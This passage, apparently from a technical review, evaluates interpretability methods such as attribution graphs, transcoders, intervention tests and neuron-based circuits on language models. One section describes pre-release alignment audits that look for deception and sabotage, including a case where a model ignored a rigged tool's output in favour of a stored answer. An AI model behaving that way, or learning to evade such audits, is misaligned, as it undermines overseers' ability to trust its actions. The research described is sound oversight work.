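Different programs can also pass the 90% threshold for the same model. Huang and colleagues pruned 21 models again with different penalties for open gates. For ten, every successful run gave the published program. For 17, every run kept either a subset or a superset of the published connections. This is far less ambiguity than Méloux and colleagues found when they listed every circuit in a tiny network, but these runs all used one search method, which may miss programs that an exhaustive search would find.

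Some evidence suggests that the programs reflect more than the model's outputs. Huang and colleagues decompiled a model trained to copy strings without repeated pairs at two points in its training, and both times it was almost perfect on all lengths. The earlier program matches the current token and the previous one separately and adds the two scores. In the later program, an MLP layer first combines three neighbouring tokens into a single variable. A surrogate fitted only to the outputs would have had almost no information with which to detect this change.

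Pruning also tests the target's internals to some extent, because it replaces parts of the target with constants and checks that the predictions stay the same. This shows that the remaining parts are sufficient when the constants are chosen to help them, but the removed parts may still contribute in the intact model. For example, the four-layer model for the most frequent letter has 16 heads, and its three-line program needs only one averaging step, so other heads could be doing the same averaging in parallel.

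An interchange intervention on the bracket checker could reveal such duplicates. After "()", the shares of "(" and ")" are equal, so the program allows the sequence to end. If a researcher overwrites a1 with the shares from "((", the program requires a closing bracket first. The researcher could make the same swap in the target's first head, which line 1 describes, without changing the second head. If the target still allowed the sequence to end, the second head would probably be supplying the count as well, and the four-line program would be an incomplete account of the target even though it matches the target's outputs 99% of the time.

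## Intervention experiments on large language models

Researchers have tested commercial language models with swaps like the one suggested for the bracket checker. They choose an intermediate step in the surrogate, change that step inside the original model, and run the remaining layers to see whether the output changes as the surrogate predicts. A failed prediction counts against the surrogate, though it can also mean that the researchers changed only part of the step.

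### From Austin to Sacramento

In the best-known example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". Haiku could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

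Lindsey and colleagues used a CLT to build an attribution graph for the prompt, then sorted the graph's features into groups by hand. One path led from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and on to features that promote the word "Austin". Another led from "capital" features to features that promote the name of a capital, and from there to "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that bypassed the "Texas" features.

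They then suppressed one group of features at a time inside Haiku. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "Austin" features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital but left the "Texas" features mostly unchanged. The answers also changed sensibly. Haiku named other state capitals when the "Dallas" features were suppressed, and it completed the sentence with something other than a capital when the features for naming a capital were suppressed.

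For the swap, the researchers found "California" features in the graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. On the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A model that relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to give that answer. The swap also worked with other places, although the features for some that were not US states had to be activated more strongly.

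A graph can also predict where in the text a step happens. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Haiku completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and added one for "green" at each token in turn. This affected the final word only when done at the line break. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

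### What belongs to the surrogate

The Dallas experiment combines parts of both models:

| Part of the experiment | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| "Texas" and "California" features | the transcoder |
| Labels and groups | the researchers |
| Vectors removed and added | the transcoder's decoder |
| Attention patterns | the original, frozen at their values before the change |
| Layers after the change | the original |
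| Measured effects on other features | the transcoder's encoder, applied to the original's internal states |
| The answer "Sacramento" | the original |

A CLT feature writes to many layers, so researchers have to choose which range of layers to change it in. Ameisen and colleagues take the MLP outputs recorded on the unchanged prompt and alter only the feature's share. For example, if a feature supplies 2 of an output of 10 and the researchers reverse its sign, they fix the output at 6. After the last layer in the range, the original model runs normally. Adding the change at every layer without fixing the outputs could count it twice, because a change in layer 2 may already alter what layer 3 writes.

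This procedure guarantees some of the results. Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word. With attention frozen, the effect of A on B is a fixed sum, so suppressing A weakens B almost automatically, a result that Ameisen and colleagues say they get "for free". The real test is whether C also weakens and the word becomes less likely. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the original model's answers because the procedure doesn't fix them in advance.

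The researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring their effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. They had more freedom in choosing the strength of the interventions. Setting a feature to zero often changed the answer too little, so they multiplied its original value by a negative number instead. In the acronym example, reversing the sign of a feature for "say _A" had only a minor effect, and a clear effect appeared at −5 times its original value. Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect. Such an experiment can confirm that a group of features changes the answer in the predicted direction, but it is a weak test of how strongly the group acts in normal use.

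The exact effects of an intervention are harder to predict than the broad ones. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, its graph has one pathway for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the feature for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the final digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for a final 9 should give 92, from 6 plus 6, but Haiku answered 91. The tens digit stayed the same in both cases, as expected from separate pathways, but the more detailed explanation of the final digit fit only the first result.

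### How well graph influence predicts ablation

Case studies can't show how often a graph's predictions hold, so Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. They set each feature's activation to zero in turn and compared the effects with the influence that the graphs assigned.

A feature's total influence on the output, counting paths of every length, predicted how much removing it changed the model's probabilities. Total influence was a better predictor than the feature's direct edge to the output, which was better than the feature's activation. This is evidence that the longer paths in the graph carry information about the original model.

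For pairs of features, the graph's influence score had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablation. Spearman correlation compares rankings, and a value of 1 means the two rankings are identical. Few pairs had a high influence score and no effect, or the reverse.

The figure is encouraging, but part of the agreement may come from the direct effects that the procedure nearly guarantees. The comparison also ignored signs, so if the graph showed one feature exciting another, the result would count as a success even if the first feature actually inhibited the second.

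### Errors that grow from layer to layer

A broader test is to disturb the surrogate and the original in the same way and compare all the resulting changes. Ameisen and colleagues ran this test on the local replacement model of their 18-layer research model, keeping the error terms constant and freezing attention in both. They changed the activation of an earlier feature or pushed the residual stream in a chosen or random direction. At each later layer, they subtracted each model's undisturbed state from its disturbed state and compared the results between the two models.

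One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity between the predicted change and the original model's change was about 0.8, and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. If the error is measured relative to the original's change, even a perfectly scaled prediction with that cosine similarity would have an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Most of the error therefore came from the direction of the predicted change rather than its size.

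The mismatch then grew, gradually in direction, while the sizes could become very inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators are the cause. When a disturbance makes the original model's residual stream larger, normalisation divides by a larger number and dampens the effect, but the local replacement model keeps dividing by the old number.

Larger CLTs did not reduce the drift. They were slightly less faithful in direction than smaller ones and had worse errors in size, even though they matched the original model's predictions more often. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities and a smaller error one layer later, but in the largest version the errors built up slightly faster over several layers.

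This mismatch was not visible in the undisturbed outputs, which match by construction. The successful case studies do not contradict the drift, because they test much less. They usually change a whole group of features and check whether a few other groups and the answer move in the expected direction. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate only at a very coarse level. They write that a graph should ideally predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature.

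Few other measurements of this kind exist. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 review, found no standalone faithfulness audits of cross-layer transcoders or attribution graphs comparable to those of sparse autoencoders.

### Prompts that graphs fail to explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate, from judgement rather than measurement, that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and they describe them as existence proofs and as a biased sample shaped by what their tools can detect. Even a successful graph captures only a small part of what the model does.

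Many failures involve attention. Haiku was asked in which year the Second World War ended, with the options A (1776), B (1945) and C (1865), and it chose B. The graph traced the answer to a feature that is active after the letter of the correct option, but it couldn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues used interventions to find three "correct answer" features that mattered, but could only conjecture how attention used them. Their standard interventions also freeze attention, so a graph can pass these tests without accounting for this part of the computation.

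Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity affects the model's answer. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to notice that the "can't answer" features are off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

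Other features may be missing from the transcoder, which leaves error nodes in the graph, or may be too narrow to match the concept a person has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature active on all of them, and larger CLTs had even more specialised features. A group of features labelled "say 'during'" is therefore partly the researchers' own construction.

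### Rewriting one layer in English

A label such as "Texas" is a claim about when a feature is active, and the Dallas experiment doesn't test how precise that claim is. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested labels by running a model with feature activations that another language model predicted from the labels. If a label describes a feature accurately, the predicted activations should match the real ones.

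Paulo and Belrose trained a transcoder with 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at a time, on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature from texts that activated it. Llama 3 8B then used each description to predict, on a scale from zero to ten, how active the feature should be on the last token of a new text. They replaced the transcoder's encoder with these predictions, kept its decoder, and ran the rest of Pythia as usual.

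They measured the damage by cross-entropy loss, which rises as the model gives lower probabilities to the words that come next. The transcoder alone raised the loss to that of an early version of Pythia trained on a quarter of the data. With all the features rewritten in English, the loss matched that of a version trained on 10% to 15% of the data. Deleting the layer's output had a similar effect.

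The main problem was that the descriptions often predicted activity in inactive features. With 32,768 features, an error rate of just 1% on inactive features would produce over 300 false activations per token, ten times the number of features that should be active. The actual error rate was about 20%, which would mean more than 6,500 false activations. Paulo and Belrose reduced these by rescaling the predictions to match the usual distribution of each feature's activations, but this also removed many correct activations.

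Some of the damage may come from Llama's poor guesses rather than from the descriptions. When Paulo and Belrose calibrated the guesses to the actual distribution of activations, the rewritten model did better than one with the layer deleted. The test covers only one layer of a small model, but it is much stricter than checking whether a labelled feature shifts an answer in the expected direction, because the descriptions also have to be right about the thousands of features that should stay off.

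Descriptions based on typical examples can also miss what a feature does. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a comparison from May 2026 in which CLT features were active on similar texts and promoted similar words, but had different causal effects. A graph's connections might help distinguish such features when their descriptions can't.

### What high agreement can vouch for

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, used prediction fidelity to defend a conclusion about a model's internal workings. They studied software that gives a chatbot long-term memory by calling a language model to extract facts from a conversation, decide whether to add, update or delete stored facts or leave them unchanged, and answer questions from the stored facts.

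Mao and colleagues traced each task in Qwen-3 models of four sizes using the per-layer transcoders from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. For each task, they set the ten most important features to zero and measured how much the probability of the model's chosen token changed. They compared this with the change after zeroing ten random features from the same layers and called the difference the causal gap. They also checked how often the replacement model's most likely token matched the original's.

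| Model size (parameters) | Gap: extracting facts | Gap: managing facts | Gap: answering | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 | 98.7% |
| 4 billion | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 | 97.3% |
| 8 billion | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 | 97.3% |
| 14 billion | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 | 98.7% |

In the smallest model, the gaps for extracting facts and answering were indistinguishable from zero. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can manage memories before they have detectable circuits for the memories' contents. They rule out a poor transcoder as the cause of the missing signal because the smallest replacement model agreed with the original 98.7% of the time.

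That inference is too strong. The agreement shows that the replacement model preserves the top token on prompts like these, but the transcoder could do that without dividing the computation into features so that ten of them account for it. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap for extracting facts rose from 0.224 with ten features to 0.358 with a hundred, so testing only ten features can miss a computation spread over many. The smallest model may spread its computation too. It answered 34% of the questions correctly, so some part of it must handle the contents at least some of the time. Attention could do much of this, and Mao and colleagues state that their finding covers only the MLP pathway they traced.

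The agreement figure comes from 50 prompts per task at each size, or 150 in all, so 98.7% means the two models differed on two prompts. The prompts end just before a word in a fixed format, and for managing facts there are only four valid choices. On harder tokens, Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for the 18-layer model agreed with its target only half the time. Mao and colleagues don't specify whether the replacement model in this comparison included error terms, and including them would make near-perfect agreement automatic.

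Repeating the experiment on Gemma 3 with a different set of transcoders provided better evidence. The smaller model again had a large gap only for managing facts. Two independently trained sets of transcoders are less likely to miss the same circuits, although both leave out attention.

The causal tests have a similar weakness. Mao and colleagues describe them as interventions on the replacement model, with attention frozen, so they don't provide the independent check that Haiku's answer did in the Dallas experiment. The researchers also scaled features up and down while the whole memory system was running, with uneven results. In the 8-billion-parameter model, zeroing the features for extracting facts and answering cut the share of facts recalled from 90% to 24%, which is strong evidence that they matter. In the 4-billion-parameter model, multiplying them by five cut recall from 84% to 22%,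 but multiplying them by ten gave 87%. A description of what the features do should let us predict that reversal.

The features were still useful for diagnosing errors. When the memory system based on the 8-billion-parameter model gave a wrong answer, zeroing each task's features in turn identified the task at fault in 76.2% of 193 cases. A language model that read the full record of each case identified it in 73.1%. This method only requires that the features reliably distinguish the three tasks, whether or not they are the units the model uses.

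### Attribution graphs in pre-release audits

Developers have begun to use attribution graphs when deciding whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes them as one of several interpretability tools that staff experimented with during the alignment assessment, the part of the review that looks for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour. The assessment also drew on automated audits of thousands of transcripts, reviews of training data and reports from trial use, so a misleading graph would have been one piece of evidence among many.

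Šekrst and Geld report that Anthropic researchers used attribution graphs to check another method's explanation of a model's behavior. The model had ignored the output of a rigged tool and repeated its own earlier answer. The researchers examined it with a natural language autoencoder, which turns an internal state into an English description. The description is judged by whether a second network can recover the state from it. According to the description, the model was using a stored answer instead of the tool's result, and the attribution graphs confirmed this.

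Here the graph itself served as the test, whereas in the Dallas experiment it supplied a hypothesis that an intervention then tested. The agreement between the two methods is some evidence, because a transcoder and a text-writing model are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. But both could miss the same cause, particularly one that works through attention. A more direct test would be to suppress the features that carried the earlier answer and check whether the model switched to the tool's result.

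Graphs are also hard to use in audits. Auditors are often interested in strange prompts, such as the scrambled malware request, and transcoders reconstruct these poorly. Each graph also takes considerable human effort to interpret. Šekrst and Geld see this as the reason researchers want less laborious methods, such as natural language autoencoders.

### Whose features are they?

Although the Dallas intervention worked well, critics can object that it shows only that the transcoder's "Texas" vector affects the answer. Later layers respond to whatever is in the residual stream, so a vector can have a strong and predictable effect even if the model never uses it as a unit.

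Šekrst and Geld add that an intervention can change a model's outputs without showing what the altered state represents. In one experiment, researchers edited a description of a model's internal state from "even numbers are rewarded" to "even numbers are penalized" and used the difference to steer the model, which changed its outputs. The steered state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the task's instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, because steering would have the same effect in each case.

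The reply is that an arbitrary vector would not have produced such specific results in the Dallas experiment. The graph correctly predicted which features would weaken and which would hardly change, and swapping in another state's features made Haiku output that state's capital. Someone who denies that Haiku represents the state at an intermediate step has to explain why the "California" features led to "Sacramento" in a prompt that mentions only Dallas. This argument doesn't require each feature to be a unit of the model, because the researchers changed whole groups of features. If Haiku stores "Texas" as one pattern and the transcoder divides it among ten features, the group can still correctly represent that pattern.

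Parasite features weaken this reply. Llama's supposed carry also passed a swap test, yet the model added almost as well without it. The corresponding test for Haiku would be to remove the "Texas" features and see whether the model still answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues did something close to this, but pushed the features to negative values instead of setting them to zero. Making a feature negative can change an answer even if the model doesn't normally rely on that feature.

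Ameisen and colleagues reasonably explain that they need the extra force because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. The model may hold some information about Texas in features that the transcoder missed, or in layers outside the chosen range. If so, setting the known features to zero would leave "Austin" in place even though the graph was right. The same result would be expected if the features were parasitic, so the test can't distinguish between the two explanations until transcoders capture more of what the model computes.

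## Comparing surrogates with the network's own neurons and with each other

Interventions could not show whether the "Texas" features belong to Haiku or only to the transcoder, but researchers can check a transcoder's features in other ways. If the features describe the network, they should be related to its weights. A second transcoder trained from different random starting values should learn them too. And two kinds of transcoder for the same network should give consistent explanations of how it reaches an answer.

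These checks aren't conclusive. A network can spread one concept over many neurons, so a correct feature may not resemble any single neuron, and two training runs can make the same mistake if the loss rewards it. But a transcoder's loss rewards only accurate outputs and few active features, so agreement with the network's neurons, or with another transcoder, is better evidence that its features are correct than a close fit is.

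### Explanations made of neurons

Researchers turned to transcoders because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons can nevertheless give compact explanations. One of their tasks uses prompts such as "The parents", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the highest-ranked ones as a circuit, and set every other neuron to its average activation. The circuit's faithfulness is

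(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the right verb's average lead over the wrong one. M is the intact model, C is the model with only the circuit's neurons working normally, and ∅ is the model with all of them set to their averages. For example, if the lead is 5 in the intact model, 4.6 with the circuit and 1 with no neurons working, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9.

A circuit of about 200 neurons scored almost perfectly, and circuits of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of an MLP layer's output vector instead of its neurons. Each entry mixes contributions from all the neurons, and circuits built from these entries were about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues also repeated a task in which the model names a state's capital given one of the state's cities. They found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps,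 such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering those neurons.

Circuits built from the network's own neurons need no error terms for a surrogate's mistakes, because the neurons are part of the model being explained. Researchers can still misinterpret what a neuron does.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons work this well, transcoders may add little. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), using 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

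These models have gated neurons. A gated neuron takes two weighted sums of the incoming vector, g and u, and its activation is

a = σ(g) · u

where σ leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. If g is 3 and u is 2, the activation is about 6. If u is −2, the activation is about −6, and the neuron adds the opposite vector to the residual stream. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign. At high activations, each unit responds mainly to one input direction, which they calculate by adding or subtracting the neuron's two weight vectors.

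A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder vector is close to a neuron's input direction and whose decoder vector is close to the same neuron's output direction. Both cosine similarities must exceed a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7. Such matches can't be due to chance, because Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 neurons per layer, and the closest of 20,480 random directions in the same space would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.08.

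The table shows how common neuron features are in some of the transcoders. The first two numeric columns are for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, with a threshold of 0.6. The last column is an average over the second half of the model, with a threshold of 0.7.

| Target model | Share of features | Share of activations | Share of activations, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
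| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (cross-layer) | 13.0% | 38.0% | 25% |

Neuron features are a minority of features but account for a large share of activations, because on average they are active more than ten times as often as other features. Shabalin and Piotrowski put this share at over half in late layers, but the figure depends on the layer and the threshold. By the stricter average in the last column, it ranged from 14% to 59% and exceeded half in seven of the 13 transcoders. It was usually lower in the first half of the model.

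This is good evidence that transcoders recover some of the network's own units, because their loss never compares features with neurons and they normally start from random values. A transcoder also partly recovered the neurons in a sparse model built by Korznikov and colleagues, but they had designed those neurons to be easy to find, unlike ordinary neurons.

The copies are inexact. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron. Researchers also need a transcoder least for the features with the clearest link to the network, since they could study the matching neurons directly.

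### How the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes

A layer's Jacobian shows how its outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. To compare two Jacobians, Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each table as one long list of numbers and calculate the cosine similarity:

alignment = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / (‖A‖ · ‖B‖)

Here Aᵢⱼ and Bᵢⱼ are matching entries, and ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ are the Euclidean lengths of the two lists. In Olah's example of a transcoder that memorised one input, the target's table has three 1s on the diagonal and the transcoder's has nine 1s. The alignment is 3/(√3 × 3), or about 0.58, even though the two models give identical outputs at that input.

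For a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the alignment between the whole transcoder and the MLP layer was about 0.3. The neuron features alone also scored about 0.3. All the other features together scored about 0.05, so they contributed almost nothing to the alignment.

A score of 0.3 is hard to judge by itself, because about 50 active features can't fully reproduce a table that depends on 10,240 neurons. A useful comparison is the score of the same number of real neurons, chosen by how strongly they were active. In late layers, the neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders.

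The measure favours features that copy single neurons. Suppose four neurons with unrelated weights are equally active. Four features that copy them reproduce the table exactly, while one feature that combines all four has an alignment of only 0.5. A feature for a concept that the model spreads over several neurons would also score lower. The score of 0.05 shows that the other features don't reproduce the layer's local responses, but some of them could still correspond to something the model represents.

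### Do the same features come back?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random initial values. When autoencoders with 131,000 features were trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. They concluded that these features are a useful way to divide up the network's activations, not a list of the features the network uses.

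Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the test to pairs of transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B. These transcoders keep exactly 64 features active at a time. They counted a feature as recurring if a single feature in the other run matched both its encoder and its decoder with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

| Features in the transcoder | Recurring | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
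| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Neuron features made up 78% of the recurring features in the smallest transcoder and 48% in the largest. Making the transcoder about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of recurring features, so almost all the added features were specific to one run.

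Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders with another method, which uses a JumpReLU threshold and a sparsity penalty. About 67,000 of 262,000 features recurred, but only 13,000 were neuron features. At least 54,000 recurring features therefore matched no single neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't know what these features represent. These results don't support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP layer.

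Some features may also fail to recur because training hardly changes them. Two runs start from different random values, so features that barely move will end up different too. In a transcoder with 64 active features, the encoder vectors of features that didn't match neurons stayed fairly close to their starting values, with a median cosine of 0.48, compared with near zero for those that did match. With the JumpReLU method, most features that were ever active moved far from their starting values, whether or not they matched neurons.

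A surrogate's starting values can also make it resemble the network's neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders at the neurons' input directions, 92% of the encoders still had a cosine above 0.5 with a neuron after training, compared with 11% after a random start. A match with the network's weights is therefore informative only if the surrogate didn't start from those weights.

Features that don't recur across training runs may still reflect real structure in the activations. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Removing unstable features did little damage to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable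 ones. But the unstable features of different runs occupied much the same region of the activation space.

For example, one run might describe a three-dimensional region with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another with (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Either set can express every vector in the region, but no direction in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none counts as recurring under the 0.7 threshold.

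The network may well use such a region, so the unstable features can carry real information as a group. An attribution graph is still unstable, however, because its nodes are individual features. A second transcoder would divide the region differently and produce a different graph for the same prompt.

### Removing the features for addition

Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 of the 14,336 neurons in one MLP layer. These neurons write mainly to a small, 16-dimensional region of the residual stream. In a transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write to the same region. Of these, 63 closely matched neurons and 24 matched them only weakly.

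They then subtracted the features' contributions from the output of the real MLP layer and measured how often the model still added correctly.

| Contribution removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 features that closely match neurons | 75.2% |
| The other 24 features | almost unchanged |

Removing the 87 features did nearly as much damage as removing the neurons. This is stronger evidence than many of the interventions on Haiku, because the experiment needed no negative activations. By contrast, removing the supposed carry feature that Sutter and colleagues found in the same model hardly affected accuracy.

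The 63 close matches account for only part of the fall in accuracy. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the other 24 features as artefacts of incomplete training, since removing them alone had no noticeable effect. But removing them after the 63 lowered accuracy by another 45 percentage points. The transcoder may have split the neurons' signal between the two groups, so that the model can still do many additions when only one group is removed. If so, the two groups together locate the signal correctly, but the transcoder introduced the split between them.

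### Better predictions with worse reconstruction

Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement model out of neurons. At each token, they kept only the most active neurons in every MLP layer, typically 32 to 128, and set the rest to zero. This alone worked badly. For Gemma 3 4B, the reconstruction error was worse than if every layer had always returned its average output. They therefore trained a linear correction for each layer:

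ŷ = W y + b

where y is the output of the remaining neurons, W is a table of learned weights, b is a list of learned constants, and ŷ is the corrected output.

With this correction, the replacement model's predictions were closer to the target's than the transcoder models' were, as measured by KL divergence. But its estimates of individual layers' outputs were still substantially worse. Adding more learned terms improved these estimates but not the predictions. This pattern held across models.

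This is possible because later layers don't use every part of a layer's output equally. Suppose the real output is (10, 10) and later layers use only the first number. An estimate of (10, 4) has a squared error of 36 but doesn't change the prediction, while an estimate of (8, 9) has a squared error of 5 and does affect it. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that part of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction but is irrelevant to what the model does.

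The comparison isn't quite fair, because the correction was trained partly to reduce the KL divergence, whereas transcoders normally learn only to reconstruct layer outputs. Two transcoders from the same study provide a cleaner test. Both were trained with the same loss and 32 active features, but one started from random values and the other from the neurons' directions. The one that started from the neurons' directions had a slightly higher reconstruction error (0.209 vs. 0.195) but a lower KL divergence (1.16 vs. 1.29). The difference is small, but it shows that a lower reconstruction error doesn't always come with a lower KL divergence, even when neither transcoder was trained to match the predictions.

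The neuron model is arguably closer to the target's mechanism, since its units are the target's own neurons. But the correction mixes those neurons' outputs in a way the target doesn't, and this mixture was trained to match the target's outputs.

### What transcoders still do better

Transcoders reconstruct layer outputs more accurately than pruned neurons, and they are much better at isolating specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases such as "social security". For each phrase, they chose the unit that best distinguished it from similar text, then checked whether the phrase appeared in the passage that activated that unit most strongly. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of phrases when the units were transcoder features and for none when they were neurons. In Qwen 3 4B, the figures were 21.7% and 0.6%, but a transcoder trained in a more standard way reached 2.6%.

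At moderate activations, features are also easier to interpret than neurons. In one test, a language model saw ten passages that activated one unit and ten that activated another, and had to decide which unit an additional passage activated. The model did about as well with neurons as with features when the passages came from the units' strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when they came from the whole range.

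One case shows how a transcoder can help. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer are active. One responds to both "red" and "transparent", one to colours in general, and one to words that look or sound like "red", such as "ted". A transcoder had features whose strongest activations were all on the word "red". A weighted sum of four neurons' output directions reproduced one such feature's decoder with a cosine of 0.85. The feature may describe how the neurons work together, or it may be a convenient label for a combination that the model never uses as a unit. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model represents such features.

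Transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope collection also gave more complete attribution graphs than the same number of neurons, as measured by replacement score. But this score partly depends on how many features are available. Zhuo and colleagues raised it from 0.577 to 0.617 by choosing the 360 active features from all layers together instead of ten from each. Of the four versions they compared, the one with the least accurate reconstruction still had the second-highest score because it had 452 active features. A graph can therefore account for more of the influence even if its features are no closer to the network's own units.

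Shabalin and Piotrowski studied base models with up to 27 billion parameters, mostly on English text. They looked mainly at strong activations on single tokens, so they could have missed information that many neurons carry weakly. Apart from the addition experiment, their evidence on faithfulness comes only from small changes to a layer's input.

They also took a preliminary look at two cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled a neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a sign that the connections across layers are unfaithful. Another explanation is that a feature built up over several layers would not resemble any single neuron in the first of those layers, even if the CLT described it correctly.

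### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model

Lange and colleagues compared the two types more directly in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*. They had shown with a Boolean network that a CLT can skip a step, and they argued that training encourages this because it penalizes extra decoder vectors only lightly. If CLTs also skip steps in language models, they should do too much of their computation in early layers.

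They trained both types on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active at a time. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, and the last layers had especially few. In the per-layer transcoders, the number of active features was similar across layers. They trained both types for all layers together, so the difference probably comes from letting the CLT's features write to later layers.

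For Gemma-2-2B, they used existing per-layer transcoders and an existing cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to build attribution graphs for memorised texts, hand-written prompts and random sentences. For each layer, they added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token from that layer and all earlier ones, then divided by the total. With per-layer transcoders, this share rose roughly steadily from the first layer to the last. With the CLT, nearly all of the total came from the first two layers.

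Both results fit the prediction, but a correct CLT would also rely more on early-layer features wherever later layers only strengthen a feature. The CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained for Qwen3-8B used the most features in a middle layer, so the concentration in early layers isn't universal. Some of the difference may also come from training, because other researchers had trained the two sets of Gemma transcoders separately.

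### Two accounts of the MIT licence

The MIT licence is a short legal text that accompanies much free software. After its words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. Lange and colleagues used both types of transcoder to study how the model does this, and the two types gave different explanations.

In the per-layer graph, two groups of features combine to produce the word "sell". One promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "sale". It receives input from features for "and/or" and for software licences, and directly from words in the licence. The other group responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "edit" or "build". On this account, Gemma mostly applies general knowledge of language, and a small memorised correction makes "sell" almost certain.

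The CLT's graph also has a feature that promotes "sell" and another that is active at the commas in this list. Both get most of their input from first- and second-layer features, which identify particular tokens or are active almost everywhere. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the features for present-tense verbs. On this account, Gemma recognises the text and looks up the next word.

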